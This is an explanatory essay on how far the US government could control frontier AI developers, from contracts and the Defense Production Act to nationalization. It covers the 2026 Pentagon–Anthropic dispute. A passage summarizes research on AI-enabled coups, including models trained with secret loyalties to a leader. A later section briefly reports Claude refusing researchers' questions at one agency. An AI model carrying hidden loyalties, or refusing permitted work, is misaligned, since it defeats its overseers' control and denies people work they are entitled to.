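A government can also compel access. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in the act's main section. The first moves the government to the front of the queue for a product that a company already sells, and officials use it routinely. The second lets the president decide how companies allocate goods and services and make them accept contracts, but presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026. Congress has to keep renewing the law, and its latest extension at that time ran only through September 2026.

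Public shareholdings leave companies partly private. The Trump administration has negotiated stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval, including about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Altman has floated the idea that leading AI companies each give the public 5 percent, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports. A compulsory stake would need a new law. In October Trump said he might consider investing in OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalizing the leading developers, according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

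A national project would go further by putting several companies' researchers and chips under one government-directed program. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Companies might join by contract if Congress provided the money. To force them to join, the government would probably rely on the allocation power, which is largely untested.

Full public ownership, which the journalist Spencer Ackerman supports, would almost certainly require an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress nationalized nuclear technology in 1946 by making a government commission the owner of fissile material and the plants that produced it, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954.

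Suppose that the military wants to use a model in a way its developer opposes:

| Degree of control | Who owns the developer | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Private shareholders | Yes, but it may lose the contract |
| Compelled access | Private shareholders | Only if a court agrees |
| Public stake of 5 percent | Mostly private shareholders | Yes |
| Public stake of 50 percent, with votes | Half public | Perhaps, but public directors could resist |
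| National project | Depends on the contracts | Probably not |
| Full public ownership | The state | No |

### What the Manhattan Project was

The United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret wartime program, the Manhattan Project. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. An Army general, Leslie Groves, directed it and answered to a few senior officials. Private companies built and ran many of the plants, but the state paid for them and made the important decisions. Most workers and most members of Congress did not know the project's purpose.

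People who want to repeat the Manhattan Project tend to copy different parts of it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in War on the Rocks). The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI and data center companies and priority for their supplies, which would have copied the project's money and urgency but left the companies private.

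Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) emphasizes secrecy and command more. He expected the government to start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with researchers from the leading companies working in a secure facility under an official chain of command. He thought the companies might join through contracts or a joint venture, as arms manufacturers do with the Pentagon. Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory and did not say how it would work.

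No atomic weapons industry existed in 1942, so the state created one. With AI, it would have to take over an existing industry with hundreds of millions of customers. The bomb also had an obvious test of success, whereas experts could disagree about whether a project had built AGI.

A national AGI project that began as a race with China could continue after the original reason for it had disappeared, as the Manhattan Project did. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else carried on.

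### Ownership as a form of democracy

Other advocates of public ownership care less about beating China than about who controls AI and profits from it. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that developers trained their models on humanity's collective work, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own part of the result. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales.

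The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the shares to block decisions that harm the public. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article Sanders published before the bill, also proposed equal representation for the government on each company's board. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, so an annual payment of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

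Using the fund to raise money could conflict with using it to control the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic lose money, as TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes, so they could not easily pay large dividends. If the fund had to sell 5 percent of its shares every year to make the payments, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years. The commissioners would also have a reason to keep share prices high, which might make them reluctant to delay a risky but profitable model.

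Sanders says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but schools and hospitals that depended on the fund would still suffer. TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

Altman's proposed 5 percent stake would provide money but very little control. At Anthropic's reported valuation of $965 billion, a stake that size would be worth about $48 billion.

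*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes a government takeover if the two companies collapse. They argue that private developers may never earn enough to satisfy investors, because new models lose their value within months and free competitors are only a little behind. Under their plan, the government would run the companies' research as national laboratories and their data centers like water or electricity utilities. Congress would oversee them, and their models could be open and free of advertising.

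Schneier and Sanders would bring pay in line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave. The government might therefore acquire the offices and models but lose many of the people who know how to improve them. Other companies might also buy the useful parts of a bankrupt developer without public help.

Ackerman (2026) makes the most drastic proposal. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take AI companies without compensation. That law would be a weak basis for confiscation, since it lets a president direct a company's work but does not transfer ownership. Congress let the law's powers to requisition property lapse in 1953. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, but confiscation could complete that process unless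 Congress kept the models away from the military and the intelligence agencies.

### Theft, racing and accountability

Supporters of a national project argue that private companies cannot protect a model from a foreign intelligence service. Merging the companies' projects would leave fewer targets. If each of three companies had a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 49 percent. A single project would reduce the risk if its own chance of theft were lower than 49 percent.

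A single state-led AGI project would have better access to government security, but it would also be a more tempting target. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the overall effect on theft unclear. It points out that the government could instead provide strong security for several private projects or require them to have it.

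Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, and other spies passed secrets from the original Manhattan Project to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In a 2022 study that Hatz summarizes, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that key AI ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Rivals would stay close behind, so he rejects plans to leave safety research until just before the final step. His evidence concerns ideas, however, and a government facility might protect a model's weights much better than its methods, because nobody can memorize a trillion numbers.

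One project would also end most racing between American companies. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because teams within a project can still compete and regulation could slow separate companies too. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

The effect on China is even less certain. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and pooling their chips would save them another four. Their lead would grow to ten months, and they could use some of that time for safety tests. But if China also pooled its chips in response and saved five months, the American lead would shrink to five. A government that had justified the project as a race might also find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

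A simpler argument for state control is that Americans elect their president and Congress can impeach him, whereas the heads of AI companies answer mainly to investors. *War on the Rocks* makes this comparison but concludes that all developers need oversight and regulation, which does not require the state to own them. Secrecy also weakens accountability. Truman learned the full details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president, so voters could not judge it. A secret AGI project would give an elected leader more power without necessarily giving voters more control.

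### One project and the concentration of power

Forethought's best guess, held with great uncertainty, is that a single Western AGI project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could, because they would have to share the president's limited time.

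Forethought's later paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the worst case. They point out that anyone seizing power has usually needed help from many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems replaced these people, a leader might need very few willing humans. Leaders could make the systems loyal to themselves, developers could train in a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the best planning and hacking abilities for itself. A single project makes each of these easier to attempt and harder for outsiders to discover.

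A well-designed project could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests that the project let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, publish its risk assessments, and be barred from political lobbying. Congress could also give outside experts the right to search for hidden loyalties. But the people in charge might abandon these policies once the project was powerful enough, whereas a company that has to compete for customers cannot as easily stop offering them good products.

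Private development could also end in a monopoly. If one company were going to pull far ahead anyway, the choice would be between a private monopoly and a public one, and the public one would at least be subject to the Constitution. Forethought accepts that the harm of centralization depends on how concentrated power would otherwise become. Its paper *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project would become a world government, and favors a project led by a coalition of democratic governments under temporary rules. That arrangement would spread power among countries, but the coalition would have to form before any member felt able to win alone.

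### The danger of sabotage

A bid to dominate AI might also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage a country that seemed close to controlling superintelligence, perhaps by hacking in to corrupt a training run or, if that failed, by bombing a data center. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the threat of sabotage should deter each side from attempting a monopoly. They consider a Manhattan Project for AGI dangerous because rivals would notice a vast secret facility and might attack it before the project succeeded.

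Nuclear deterrence was simpler because a country threatened to retaliate after an attack, which would be obvious. With AI, a government would have to strike before its rival succeeded, so it would need to know when that was about to happen. Critics doubt that it could. Satellites cannot detect a better algorithm, and there is no agreed point at which ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance.

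Critics also question how much sabotage would achieve. If a hacker destroyed a week's training, engineers could restart from a saved copy, losing only that week's work. To protect its work, a country could spread it across many sites or build them underground. Bombing the sites might delay a project longer, but it would risk a war between nuclear powers, so a rival might not believe the threat. Governments that did believe it could hide their projects, which would make it harder for every country to estimate its rivals' progress.

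These criticisms weaken the argument that the threat of sabotage could keep lasting stability, but they do less to show that a national project would be safe from attack. A frightened rival might attack even if it was unlikely to succeed. The danger also depends on the project's purpose. A government laboratory that openly studied safety would probably alarm China less than one whose stated purpose was to win a race. Private companies could provoke the same fear if their government seemed ready to use their models for domination.

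### The loss of competition

The economic objection applies even if AGI is far away. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He regards markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. Under state ownership, officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, and might overlook a better method that nobody had yet tried. He would address concerns about wealth and safety with broad taxes and general rules.

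Schneier and Sanders answer that American public laboratories have produced major innovations in spaceflight and nuclear power. These examples show that governments can achieve ambitious goals, but a laboratory with a defined mission is different from an industry serving millions of customers with different needs. Thierer's argument is strongest against the 2024 commission, which wanted to speed up AGI development. People who want AGI to arrive more slowly may not mind if a government project is less inventive, as long as foreign developers slow down too.

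Even a small stake can distort competition. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, which counted the government's 41 stakes, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has an interest in some of the teams. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of a rival, officials reviewing both companies' models would have a financial reason to favor OpenAI. Altman's plan to include all the leading companies would reduce this bias among those companies but leave new ones at a disadvantage.

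### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how far the American government could control a frontier developer without owning it. Anthropic's models were already running on classified military networks, under a contract that excluded two uses. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains both exclusions. Amodei, the company's chief executive, thought that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values, and that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

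The Pentagon had agreed to these terms, but in January Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he gave Amodei until that Friday to accept. The Pentagon threatened that if Anthropic refused, it would stop using the company's models, designate the company a supply-chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as essential to national security.

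The legal strength of the production act threat depended on what the government demanded. Rozenshtein thought the government had a reasonable argument if it only wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, though Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. An order to retrain the model and remove its safeguards would have looked much more like a demand for a new product, and it might also have violated the company's freedom of speech. No court had to decide because, according to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat that Friday in favor of the risk designation and a government-wide ban.

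Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and President Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude (Fortune, 2026). In August, she ruled that designation unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticizing it, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even though it supposedly considered the company a saboteur, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

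On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority considered the Pentagon's worry reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as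 supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore still make contractors remove Claude from its projects. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests the ruling could extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

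Supporters of state control can cite the military's side of the dispute. An elected government found that a private supplier could limit what its armed forces did, and people could die if a model refused an order during a battle. A government with its own frontier model would not have this problem. Amodei himself accepts that military decisions belong to the Pentagon.

Opponents can reply that this independence was valuable. Anthropic could publicly object to domestic surveillance and take the government to court. Researchers in a national project might object internally, but they would have much less power to stop a use they considered wrong. If Judge Lin was right that the government retaliated, the case also suggests how officials might treat dissent inside a project they controlled completely.

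A company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms was a limited check, because other leading companies reportedly accepted them for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI did so for classified work too. The government could also pressure a company without winning in court. Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to set the rules for military AI. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whether a private company or a state laboratory supplied the model.

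### Whether the same arguments apply to chatbots

Almost none of these arguments would justify state control of an ordinary chatbot or image generator. A foreign spy who stole one would gain little, because anyone can already download comparable models. Competition may lead companies to make their chatbots flatter teenagers, but New York has banned that feature without taking control of any company. Taking over an image generator would not stop a programmer from building a nudify app on a free model.

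Accountability to voters is an even weaker reason for a takeover, because officials could use a state-run chatbot to influence what millions of people read about politics. That danger is larger than most of the harms a takeover might prevent.

The security case for a national project depends on a forecast that AGI will give its owner a large advantage over everyone else soon enough to justify acting now. Today's frontier models support only part of this case. A stolen model that can break into company networks would be dangerous, so the government has good reason to help developers guard their weights and to seek early access for defenders. It can do both by contract or regulation.

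The case for sharing wealth depends on profits instead. A public fund could hold shares in a company that sold only image generators, if the company was valuable enough, and Sanders's sales threshold does not mention AGI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders dismiss AGI as a fanciful goal. Under their plan, the state would run ChatGPT and Claude as they exist today, so the chatbots would need strong protection against political interference with their answers.

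Some measures would also be harder to reverse than others if the forecast proved wrong. If AGI took another 30 years, the government could let a contract expire or sell a 5 percent stake. Breaking up a national project would be much harder once its researchers and chips were in one place. If AGI arrived early, the project's leaders might have the power and a strong motive to resist a breakup.
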